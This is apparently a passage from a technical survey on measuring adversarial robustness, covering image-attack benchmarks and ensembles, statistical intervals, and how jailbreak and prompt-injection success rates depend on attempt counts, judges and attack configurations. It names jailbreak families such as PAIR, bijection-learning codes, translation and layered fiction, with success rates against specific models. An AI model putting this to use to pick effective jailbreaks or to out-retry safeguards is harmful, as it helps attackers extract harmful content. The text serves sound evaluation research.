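*AttackBench* tests existing code instead of new combinations. It collects 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six public libraries and from the attacks' original authors, and runs them with default settings on the nine networks, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 from ImageNet. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.

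Every attack had the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. To enforce it without editing the attacks' code, the developers put each model in a wrapper that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no further progress.

For attacks that work at one fixed ε, *AttackBench* divides the same limit on passes among ten runs to find each image's distance. Under ℓ∞, the first run uses ε = 1/255. The search doubles ε after each failure or halves it after each success until it has one value that works and one that doesn't, then narrows the gap by binary search.

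The score compares an attack's security curve with the attack frontier of all the implementations. Scionis and colleagues later named this score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (accuracy without an attack × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (accuracy without an attack × ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here ε₀ is the size at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas extend only to ε₀. The first term in each bracket is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded. The index is therefore the share of the frontier's damage that one attack achieves, from 0% to 100%.

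If the pool for model A contains only the original attack and the weaker version that needs perturbations twice as large, the frontier is the original attack's curve, which reaches zero at 20/255 and has an area of 8.2. Accuracy without an attack is 90%, so the first term is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The weaker attack's area up to 20/255 is 13.2, so its AOI is (18 − 13.2) / (18 − 8.2), or 49%.

The table shows the best and worst implementations on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five models. σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks.

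| Norm | Best | AOI | Worst | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | PDPGD | 39.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD (ART library) | 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | BIM (ART library) | 22.6% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted | 97.6% | Brendel–Bethge (Foolbox library) | 32.0% |

PDPGD is the best attack under ℓ1 and the worst under ℓ0, which supports Sheatsley and colleagues' finding about norms. But some attacks perform well across models. σ-zero ranked first on all five CIFAR-10 models under ℓ0, though against only five competing implementations.

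The worst ℓ∞ result in AttackBench came from the Foolbox version of an attack that had done well in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, where its developers found that it needed little tuning. The Foolbox version succeeded on only 43% of images, even with no limit on perturbation size, which suggests a fault in the code or in how it was run.

The gap between the two versions of APGD mentioned earlier, 26% against 90.9% under ℓ1, comes mainly from a default setting. The ART library's version restarts five times, while the original starts once, and the extra restarts used up the passes before the search reached smaller perturbations. On ImageNet it was the original code that did badly:

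| APGD on ImageNet | Original code, cross-entropy | AdvLib library, DLR |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 36.2% | 95.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 39.1% | 97.0% |

These gaps come from default settings, but other problems were plain bugs. For example, one library's DeepFool crashed on images with certain labels.

AttackBench gives every attack the same limit on passes, which suits some attacks better than others. Restarting an attack five times could help if more passes were allowed. The C&W attack normally runs for 10,000 steps, several times over, so AttackBench had to shorten it. Members of the AttackBench team also developed σ-zero, DDN and the AdvLib library, all of which did well. All the code is public, so outsiders can check whether a different limit would change the ranking.

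No implementation scored 100% on average under any norm. Even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found, so combining attacks can improve results.

### Dividing queries among attacks

Running a whole pool of attacks on every new model would take a lot of compute, so Scionis and colleagues looked for small ensembles that come close to the frontier within a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes). Their pool had seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD they adapted for the purpose. They also ran each attack with each of the nine most likely wrong labels as its target and, where the attack allowed it, from five random starting points.

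A greedy algorithm divides the queries. It starts with none assigned and repeats these steps:

1. For every attack, it considers raising the allocation to each higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
2. It works out how much each change would raise the average AOI, and divides that by the number of queries added.
3. It makes the change with the largest gain per query.

If 300 more queries for one attack would raise the average by 0.6 points, and 100 more for another would raise it by 0.3, the algorithm picks the second. It stops when it runs out of queries or when nothing improves the score.

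Scionis and colleagues recorded the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller one, so a user can start with the cheapest and extend it later. Under ℓ∞, the algorithm divided the first 4,000 queries as follows:

| Attack | First run | Random restarts |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 0 |
| Adapted APGD, cross-entropy | 700 | 100 |
| Adapted APGD, DLR | 700 | 1,700 |

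PDPGD received nothing until the largest ensemble. Restarting a strong attack was often worth more than adding a different one.

The algorithm chose these allocations using 17 models, and the researchers tested them on 13 others. The average AOI on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points at every tier and under every norm. This is good evidence that the allocations are not tailored to the 17 models, but the test was fairly easy because nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same papers or research groups as some of the 17.

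### The comparison with AutoAttack

The largest ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13 held-out models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below those lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. This matters most under ℓ∞, where the two averages are only about 0.3 points apart, at 99.6% for the ensemble and 99.2% for AutoAttack.

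Comparing the methods at the standard perturbation size avoids the problem. The table shows on how many of the 13 held-out models each method left the lower robust accuracy, and so gave the tighter estimate.

| Norm | Ensemble lower | Tied | AutoAttack lower | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | Ensemble 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 1 | 0 | Ensemble 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 4 | 8 | AutoAttack 0.2 points lower |

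The ℓ2 gains are the clearest and are largest on ImageNet, where the ensemble cut one model's accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under the ℓ2 norm.

Under ℓ∞, the norm that most papers use, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger than the ensembles. The two methods tied on four models, one of which had 0% accuracy under both. The difference averaged two images in 1,000 and was at most nine. AutoAttack also needed fewer queries, at most about 6,700 per image on these models. Scionis and colleagues point out that the comparison favors AutoAttack, which concentrates on one perturbation size, while their ensembles are designed to lower the whole curve. A researcher who needs only the usual ℓ∞ figure still has little reason to switch from AutoAttack, but the ensembles are more useful for measuring a full curve or testing under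 another norm.

### What "optimal" means here

In all three grids, the standard for a perfect attack comes from the attacks in the grid. Suppose a researcher adds a third attack to the pool for model A, and it needs perturbations half as large as the original attack's. The frontier now reaches zero at 10/255. The original attack's AOI drops from 100% to 49%, and the weaker version's from 49% to 20%, although neither attack has changed. Likewise, when a new attack improves the frontier in AttackBench, the leaderboard software recalculates every score from stored results.

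An AOI close to 100% therefore means that an attack or ensemble finds nearly everything the pool can find, but attacks outside the pool may find more. On one held-out ImageNet model, the largest ensemble had an ℓ∞ AOI of 99.4% and left 33.1% accuracy at the standard size, while AutoAttack, which was not in the pool, left 32.2%. Testing on held-out models doesn't address this, because their frontier comes from the same pool, which contains only gradient-based attacks.

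Comparisons between attacks are more reliable. If one attack finds smaller perturbations than another on the same images, with the same limit, no later discovery can reverse that result. The successes on the frontier also stand, and a larger pool of attacks can lower the curve but not raise it. Determining how much further the curve could fall requires a lower bound from certification, not more attacks.

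## What do curves and grids show for language-model jailbreaks?

An attack on an image classifier has a natural limit, which is the size of the change to the image. A change of 8/255 per color value leaves a cat looking like a cat, and researchers can plot accuracy as that limit grows. Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent. Someone can completely reword a harmful request, translate it or put it in a story and still be asking for the same thing, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of the attack's strength. Researchers therefore plot an effort curve instead of a security curve. They fix a list of harmful requests and plot the attack success rate (ASR) against the search budget, usually the number of attempts at each request.

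Deciding whether an attack succeeded is also harder for language models than for classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong. A judge has to assess each reply, so every point on a curve and every cell in a grid depends on the judge as well as on the attack and the target model.

### Success within K attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

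P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 400. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* uses these figures to show that an attack can score far higher just because it gets more tries.

The formula works for one request, but it overestimates the success rate when applied to the average over many requests, unless they are all equally hard. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but the success rate after 90 attempts is 42%, not the 60% the formula gives. The easier requests succeed early, and further attempts on the rest always fail.

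Published effort curves flatten in this way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three points from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The last column of the table applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

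| Attempts | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Formula with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build the differences in difficulty into the calculation. They assume that each request has its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large K, this gives

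ASR after K attempts ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks by the same factor whenever K grows tenfold. With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut that share in half.

They tested this with three attacks, two target models and two judges, on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative, estimating p separately for each request and putting it into the formula, gave an average error of 12 points. It assigns a success probability of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts. But a request with a true success probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

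The Beta model's curve always approaches 100% as K grows, so it cannot represent a request that the language model will never answer. The experiments support the Beta model up to 1,000 attempts, but an extrapolation to a million would partly reflect the shape that Feng and colleagues assumed.

Effort curves can also cross. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that uses a specially trained model succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that makes random changes to the text. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. A paper that allows one attempt and a paper that allows 100 could therefore both correctly rank these attacks, but in opposite orders.

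*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score instead of a curve. A success on the first step counts as 1, later successes count for less, and failures count as 0. Like the area under a security curve, this score can be the same for very different attacks. An attack that succeeds immediately on half the requests scores 50%, and so does one that succeeds on every request but so late that each success counts for half. A defender who can block users after a few attempts should worry much more about the first attack.

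The number of attempts is only a rough measure of an attack's effort. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack runs 250 optimization steps to prepare a prompt that gets a single reply, while another uses no optimization and collects up to 25 replies per request. Giving both the same number of replies would not equalize their effort.

### Best, average and union

Maple and colleagues built small grids for two attacks, using 100 HarmBench requests and HarmBench's classifier as the judge. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after seeing the target model's replies. The PAIR grid combined three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, for nine configurations. Bijection learning teaches the target model a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code. The bijection learning grid combined six levels of encoding with six numbers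 of teaching examples, for 36 configurations.

They summarize each grid with two measures:

Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Union Coverage = (number of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds) / (number of requests)

A VSM of 0 means every configuration does equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one is far above the average. Union Coverage combines results request by request, like the per-example minimum for image attacks.

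| Attack and target model | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

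In every grid, the best configuration misses 18% to 33% of requests that some other configuration breaks. Someone who saw only the 17% for Llama-3.1-8B would badly underestimate how many of the 100 requests attacks can break.

The VSM is harder to interpret because it depends on which weak configurations the researchers include. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the three configurations with three rounds have a mean of 59%, so a grid of only those three would have a VSM of about 0.14 instead of 0.425. The six configurations with fewer rounds lower the mean but add nothing to Union Coverage, which is already 88% with three rounds.

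In the bijection grids, the best result on all three models came from a setting that, by the paper's definition, leaves all 26 letters unchanged. The target sees teaching examples, but the request is in plain text. The 81% on Mistral-7B may therefore mostly show how readily that model answers harmful requests. The tables don't include a run with the requests alone, so they don't show how much the attack adds.

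### A baseline of repeated runs

Maple and colleagues read the gap between the best configuration and the union as a sign that the configurations are complementary, meaning that different ones succeed on different requests. But a language model's replies usually vary from run to run, so repeating one configuration can also break new requests. Their published averages allow a simple check, which is not in the paper. If 36 runs were independent, all requests were equally hard and each run succeeded at the grid's mean rate, the formula for K attempts would give these unions:

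| Target model | Mean ASR | Calculated union of 36 identical runs | Observed Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.94% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.08% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.69% | 63% | 43% |

Repeating one mediocre configuration 36 times could therefore match the 100% on Mistral-7B and exceed the observed union on the other two models. The same calculation for PAIR's three templates on Mistral-7B gives 49%, 78% and 93% for one, two and three rounds, compared with observed unions of 48%, 75% and 88%.

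A high union does not by itself show that configurations complement one another, but these figures don't rule it out. Real requests differ in difficulty, so 36 real repeats would probably break fewer of them than calculated. To settle the question, researchers would have to run one configuration 36 times and compare its union with the grid's. Maple and colleagues used a single stream of attempts for PAIR to keep the effect of repeated sampling out of the results, but with only one run in each cell, nobody can separate the effect of a template from chance.

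The detailed grid for Llama-3.1-8B offers better evidence than its union. All the successes came from two levels of encoding, one that changes no letters and one that changes eight of the 26. The six runs without encoding broke 31 requests between them, and the six partly encoded runs broke 16. Independent runs with the same success rates would have broken about 49 and 30, so runs at the same level tended to succeed on the same requests. But the two levels had only four requests in common, about as many as chance would produce. This suggests that encoding breaks some requests that plain text doesn't, although the numbers are small.

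Why the union is high matters more to a defender than to an attacker. If different templates succeed on different requests, the defender has to train the model against each template. If the successes come mostly from repeated attempts, limiting how often a user can retry may help more.

### Three judges, three rankings

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares eight attacks on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests and three judges. The first, a keyword judge, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the listed refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between replies. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which assesses whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Each figure below covers 150 combinations of request and model.

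| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layered fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation is the best of the eight attacks according to the keyword judge and the classifier, and the worst according to the language-model judge. Much of the gap arises because Vicuna only translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 cases, a reply that contains no refusal phrase but gives no help. The judges can't be ordered from lenient to strict, however, since the classifier counts no successes for the fictional scenario and the language-model judge counts 56.

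Comparisons with human labels confirm that the choice of judge matters, though they disagree about how good the better judges are:

- In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a keyword rule wrongly flagged 23% of the replies that people considered safe, while GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 88% of the time.
- *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 labeled replies. About one in six of the replies that a dedicated classifier flagged were not jailbreaks. Three language-model judges made fewer false accusations on the whole, but they found only between 6% and 65% of the real jailbreaks.
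- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judges did no better than chance, on average, on the unusual replies that attacks tend to produce.

A judge that does well on ordinary replies may fail on the output of a new attack, so we can't assume that its accuracy in one cell of a grid holds in another.

Changing the search procedure can reverse the ranking of two attacks even when the judge stays the same. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the fictional scenario 64% to 32% under the original settings. The researchers then gave the fictional scenario five replies per request instead of one, and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one. With these settings, the fictional scenario won 66% to 16%. Both attacks had at most five replies in the second comparison, but rewriting also had one starting point instead of five, so the experiment doesn't isolate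 the effect of the number of attempts.

### Judge errors add up

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the researchers sent 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, with no jailbreak. With one reply per request, the success rate was 0% under all three judges. With 100 replies per request, it rose to 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%.

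Repetition evidently exposed some real failures, since a person found many too. But it also gave each judge 100 chances per request to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 36 for about 52% of requests that the model handled safely every time:

1 − 0.98^36 ≈ 52%

A union over attacks on a deterministic image classifier doesn't have this problem, because anyone can recheck each error. Rerunning a language-model judge on the same reply is a weaker check, because the judge may repeat its mistake.

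Judges also miss real successes, but an attacker who keeps trying will often produce another harmful reply, which the judge may catch. A false alarm, however, stays in the union of recorded successes. A judge that underestimates the success rate on single attempts can therefore overestimate it after many attempts.

A false-positive rate of 2% is realistic for a judge. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured 2.3% for their judge on 600 human-labeled replies, and 7.6% on requests about chemical threats. Their judge is stricter than most, since it counts an attack as successful only if the reply complies, addresses the request and contains enough items from a list of harmful details written for that request.

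The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful. In the bijection grid for Llama-3.1-8B, the judge flagged none of the 2,400 replies from 24 of the 36 configurations, whereas a steady error rate of 2% would have produced about 48 false alarms. Judges make most of their mistakes on particular kinds of reply, so the 52% is a warning rather than an estimate for that grid. A person could read all the flagged replies in a grid this small, since Llama-3.1-8B produced only 97.

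### Counting jailbreaks that work widely

Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organization FAR.AI, avoid most of these errors by counting universal jailbreaks. They define these as configurations that succeed on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as explosives or cyberattacks. They listed 67 known techniques, which combine into more than 100 million configurations. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester put together 500 more.

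Testing all 1,500 configurations on every request would have cost too much, so the testing had three stages. A configuration first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Those that passed both stages were tested on the full set of 72 requests and needed 54 successes. The new requests in the second stage help filter out configurations that passed the first by luck. A configuration that works 20% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing the first stage, but about a 0.1% chance of passing the second. Occasional judge errors have little effect, because a false-positive rate of 2.3% would account for fewer than two of the 54 required successes.

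The results from July 2026 differ enormously between models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random configurations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random configurations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. An average over configurations depends heavily on who chose them, which is also a reason to be careful with the mean in Maple and colleagues' VSM. The models ranked in the same order in both pools, so their ranking is more reliable than either percentage.

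The cost in dollars is a more meaningful measure of effort than a count of attempts, though it assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. The zeros need more caution because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they consider especially effective against the most robust models, and because their judge missed 24% of the real jailbreaks in the labeled sample. They acknowledge that a model with no failures in this test may still be insecure.

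### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Some developers now publish points from an effort curve in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. The examples here concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but the measurement problems are the same. In February 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave results by environment, number of attempts and use of safeguards. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

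More recently, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that the success rate after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is a clear improvement at that budget, but a single point doesn't determine the rest of the curve. After 100 attempts, the rate would still be 2% if attacks succeed on the first attempt in 2% of the scenarios and never in the rest, but about 13% if every attempt has the same small chance of success in every scenario.

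Readers also need to know what a success rate measures. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but the published rate was the share of all attacks that succeeded. A rate of 1% could mean that the attacker succeeded once in every environment, or that it succeeded on every attempt in 1% of environments. The share of environments broken at least once would be 100% in the first case and 1% in the second.

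## How precise is robust accuracy measured on a few hundred examples?

A thorough attack can take thousands of passes through the model for every image, so researchers often run it on only 50 to 1,000 test examples. The resulting figure can be wrong for two unrelated reasons. The sample may be easier or harder than the images it stands for, and the attack may have missed adversarial examples. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines robust accuracy for one finite set of images. For the wider population that those images come from, the relationship is

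measured accuracy = true robust accuracy + attack error + sampling error

Sampling error can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low, and it shrinks as the researcher tests more examples. Attack error, which occurs when the attack misses adversarial examples that exist, always pushes the measurement up, and testing more examples doesn't reduce it. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 50%, and the attack misses adversarial examples for another 10% of images. A researcher who tests 50 images will get about 60%, give or take 14 points, and that range often includes the true value. With 10,000 images, the result is 60%, give or take one point, and that range almost certainly excludes the true value.

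### Intervals for one perturbation size

Each example counts as 1 if it survives the attack and 0 if it doesn't. If a share p of all such images would survive, this count has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent examples divides the variance by n, and its square root is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of random samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of p. The table shows this margin in percentage points.

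| Examples | 50% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±12.7 | ±8.3 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±6.4 | ±4.2 |
| 512 | ±4.3 | ±4.0 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 | ±1.9 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.9 | ±0.6 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. A leaderboard that attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has no sampling error for that test set. The ±0.9 in the last row describes how far its score might differ on new images of the same kind.

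An attack can miss adversarial examples, and these misses can only raise the measured robust accuracy. If 60% of 1,000 images survive the attack, the 95% confidence interval for sampling error alone runs from about 57% to 63%. The true robust accuracy is very probably below 63%, but it could be far below 57% if the attack missed many adversarial examples.

The simple formula is unreliable when almost all the examples survive or almost none do. If 48 of 50 survive, it gives an interval from 90.6% to 101.4%. If all 50 survive, it gives a margin of zero, even though 50 images can't rule out failures on others. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed share. It gives 86.5% to 98.9% for 48 survivors and 92.9% to 100% for 50. An exact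 interval based on the binomial distribution is also an option and is usually a little wider.

When a test finds no successes in n tries, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 among 1,000 configurations drawn at random from more than 100 million. The share of all configurations that would pass their test is therefore probably below 0.3%, but 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000 configurations.

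### Repeated runs do not add examples

In many papers, the "±" measures the variation between repeated runs on the same images, not the uncertainty from testing on only a few hundred images. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) tests a certified defense that masks the irrelevant parts of an image. To save computation, its main CIFAR-10 certification tests use 200 images, and it reports standard deviations over three random seeds. One comparison method has an accuracy of 64.3% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The standard error from using only 200 images is 3.4 points, 17 times as large.

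Using only 200 images matters more for small gaps than for large ones. On images without added backgrounds, at the lowest noise level, a fixed mask scores 73.9% and the adaptive mask 72.6%, a difference of fewer than three images. With the largest backgrounds and the most noise, the adaptive mask scores 56.3% and the best alternative 41.3%. Even if the two methods' results were unrelated, the margin of error on that gap would be about ±10 points, so 200 images are enough to support the main finding. Lyu and colleagues also report results for larger test sets in an appendix.

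Tests of language models raise the same issue, because researchers can send each request many times. If half of 50 requests always succeed and the other half never do, 100 attempts at each produce 5,000 replies, but the margin for the success rate on new requests is still ±14 points. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports rates over 150 combinations of 50 requests with three models. For a rate near 50%, the margin would be ±8 points if the combinations were independent and ±14 if each request succeeded on all three models or on none. The true margin probably lies between the two. These margins also assume that the requests resemble a random draw from some larger set, which is doubtful for a list that researchers wrote by hand.

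### A band for a whole curve

The intervals above apply to one ε that the researcher chose in advance. Someone reading a security curve sees every point and may pick out the most striking one. If each point has its own 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is greater than 5%.

A curve built from one distance per image allows a simple solution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, named after three statisticians, limits how far the distribution of a random sample can stray from the distribution it came from. With probability at least 1 − α, the measured curve lies within

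√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

of the curve that the same attack would produce on the whole population, at every ε at once. For a 95% band, α is 0.05. A researcher who needs only five perturbation sizes, chosen in advance, can instead give each of them a 99% interval, which keeps the chance of any miss at or below about 5%. The table compares the margins where accuracy is 50%.

| Examples | One size | Five sizes | Every size |
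|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | ±4.3 | ±5.7 | ±6.0 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.1 | ±4.3 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.3 | ±1.4 |

A band that covers the entire curve is only a little wider than intervals that cover five points. But its width is the same everywhere, so it is wider than necessary where accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. With the ten images used for model A, the band would be ±43 percentage points.

Read horizontally, the band gives a range for the median distance. With 512 images, the population median lies between the values of ε where the measured curve passes 56% and 44%. The area under the curve is a mean distance, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the distances divided by √n. Model A's distances have a standard deviation of 6.1, in units of 1/255, so ten images give a standard error of 1.9, which is more than A's lead of 1.3 over model B. With 1,000 images and the same standard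 deviation, the standard error would be about 0.2.

None of this covers attack error. The ideal curve could lie anywhere below the upper edge of the band.

### Two models on the same images

Researchers usually want to know which of two models is more robust, and for this a small sample can be better than the table suggests. Suppose they attack two models on the same 1,000 images, with these results:

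| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 560 | 40 |
| A fails | 20 | 380 |

Model A has 60% robust accuracy and model B has 58%. If the researchers had tested each model on its own sample, the margin on the 2-point gap would be ±4.3 points, and the result would mean very little. On a shared sample, an unusually hard image tends to hurt both models, so much of the sampling error cancels. With b images that only A gets right and c that only B gets right,

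standard error of the gap = (1/n) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

For b = 40 and c = 20, this is 0.77 points. The gap is therefore 2 points with a margin of ±1.5, which puts A ahead. The 940 images on which the models agree don't help determine which is better. Of the other 60, A alone is correct on 40, and a split at least that uneven would occur a little over 1% of the time if each model were equally likely to be the correct one. Randomly swapping the two models' results, as described for multiverse analysis, is equivalent to tossing a coin for each of those 60 images.

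The benefit depends on how often the models disagree. If A alone survived on 200 images and B alone on 180, the gap would still be 2 points, but its margin would be ±3.8. Readers can't calculate this margin from the two accuracies, so papers need to publish the results for each image, or at least the two counts. Many of the rank changes that Scionis and colleagues found on 1,000 images involve gaps of this size.

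To show that two curves cross, researchers need two such comparisons, with one model clearly ahead at a smaller ε and the other clearly ahead at a larger ε. They should choose both values of ε in advance or account for having searched for them.

*StyleAT* (2026), which tests defenses for face recognition, includes intervals but does not make full use of the fact that the defenses are tested on the same images. It uses the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the tested images, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the accuracy. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 draws. One set has only 156 images, and more draws cannot make up for that. The new defense has a consistent lead on this set, but the intervals overlap throughout, so the paper concludes that the lead falls short of full statistical separation.

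Requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict a test. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is well established, as they do for A and B above. Bootstrapping the per-image difference would account for both models being tested on the same images. The paper also compares intervals at neighboring attack strengths and finds that those for the two weakest overlap. If the attack tries everything at the higher strength that it tried at the lower one, images can only move from surviving to failing. Ten such moves would be strong evidence of a real drop, even if the intervals overlapped almost completely.

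### Diffusion purification: 512 images and several attacks

A defense called DiffPure is a useful case for comparing the two errors. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* as a way to clean each image before classifying it. DiffPure adds random noise, which should drown out the attacker's perturbation, and then uses a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step, to recover a clean picture. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable network without extra training data.

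Each step of the attack usually required 50 to 150 evaluations of the diffusion model, so they tested all the methods on the same random set of 512 images. To defend this choice, they compared 25 scores for existing defenses on these images with the scores on RobustBench. One ImageNet model scored 31.06% on the subset and 29.22% on the leaderboard. The largest difference was 3 points, for a CIFAR-10 model that scored 59.18% on the subset and 56.17% on the leaderboard. All 25 differences are within the roughly ±4 points that the formula gives for 512 images.

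The subset happened to be slightly easy for models under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Ten of the 11 models did better on it than on the leaderboard, and the average gain across all 11 was 1.2 points. All the models were tested on the same images, so their sampling errors are not independent and mostly cancel when the models are compared with one another. Nie and colleagues wrote that the methods' relative performance stayed the same, which is nearly right, although three pairs of models with the same architecture swapped places. The models in each pair were less than a point apart on the leaderboard.

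DiffPure's lead of 5.4 points on 512 images is within the margin of error of ±5.7 points that would apply if the two models' results were unrelated. A paired comparison would establish the lead if the models disagreed on fewer than about 200 images. Unrelated results would produce about 224 disagreements, so even a modest tendency to fail on the same images would be enough. Under ℓ2, the smaller version of DiffPure led its closest rival by 78.58% to 78.32%, or about one image.

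The attack used in 2022 was a more serious problem than the number of images. Calculating the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, pointed out that the adjoint method's accuracy depends on a numerical solver. They instead calculated gradients through a denoising process short enough to differentiate directly, and used those gradients to guide the attack on the full defense. They also averaged the gradient over 20 draws of the noise at each of 200 PGD steps.

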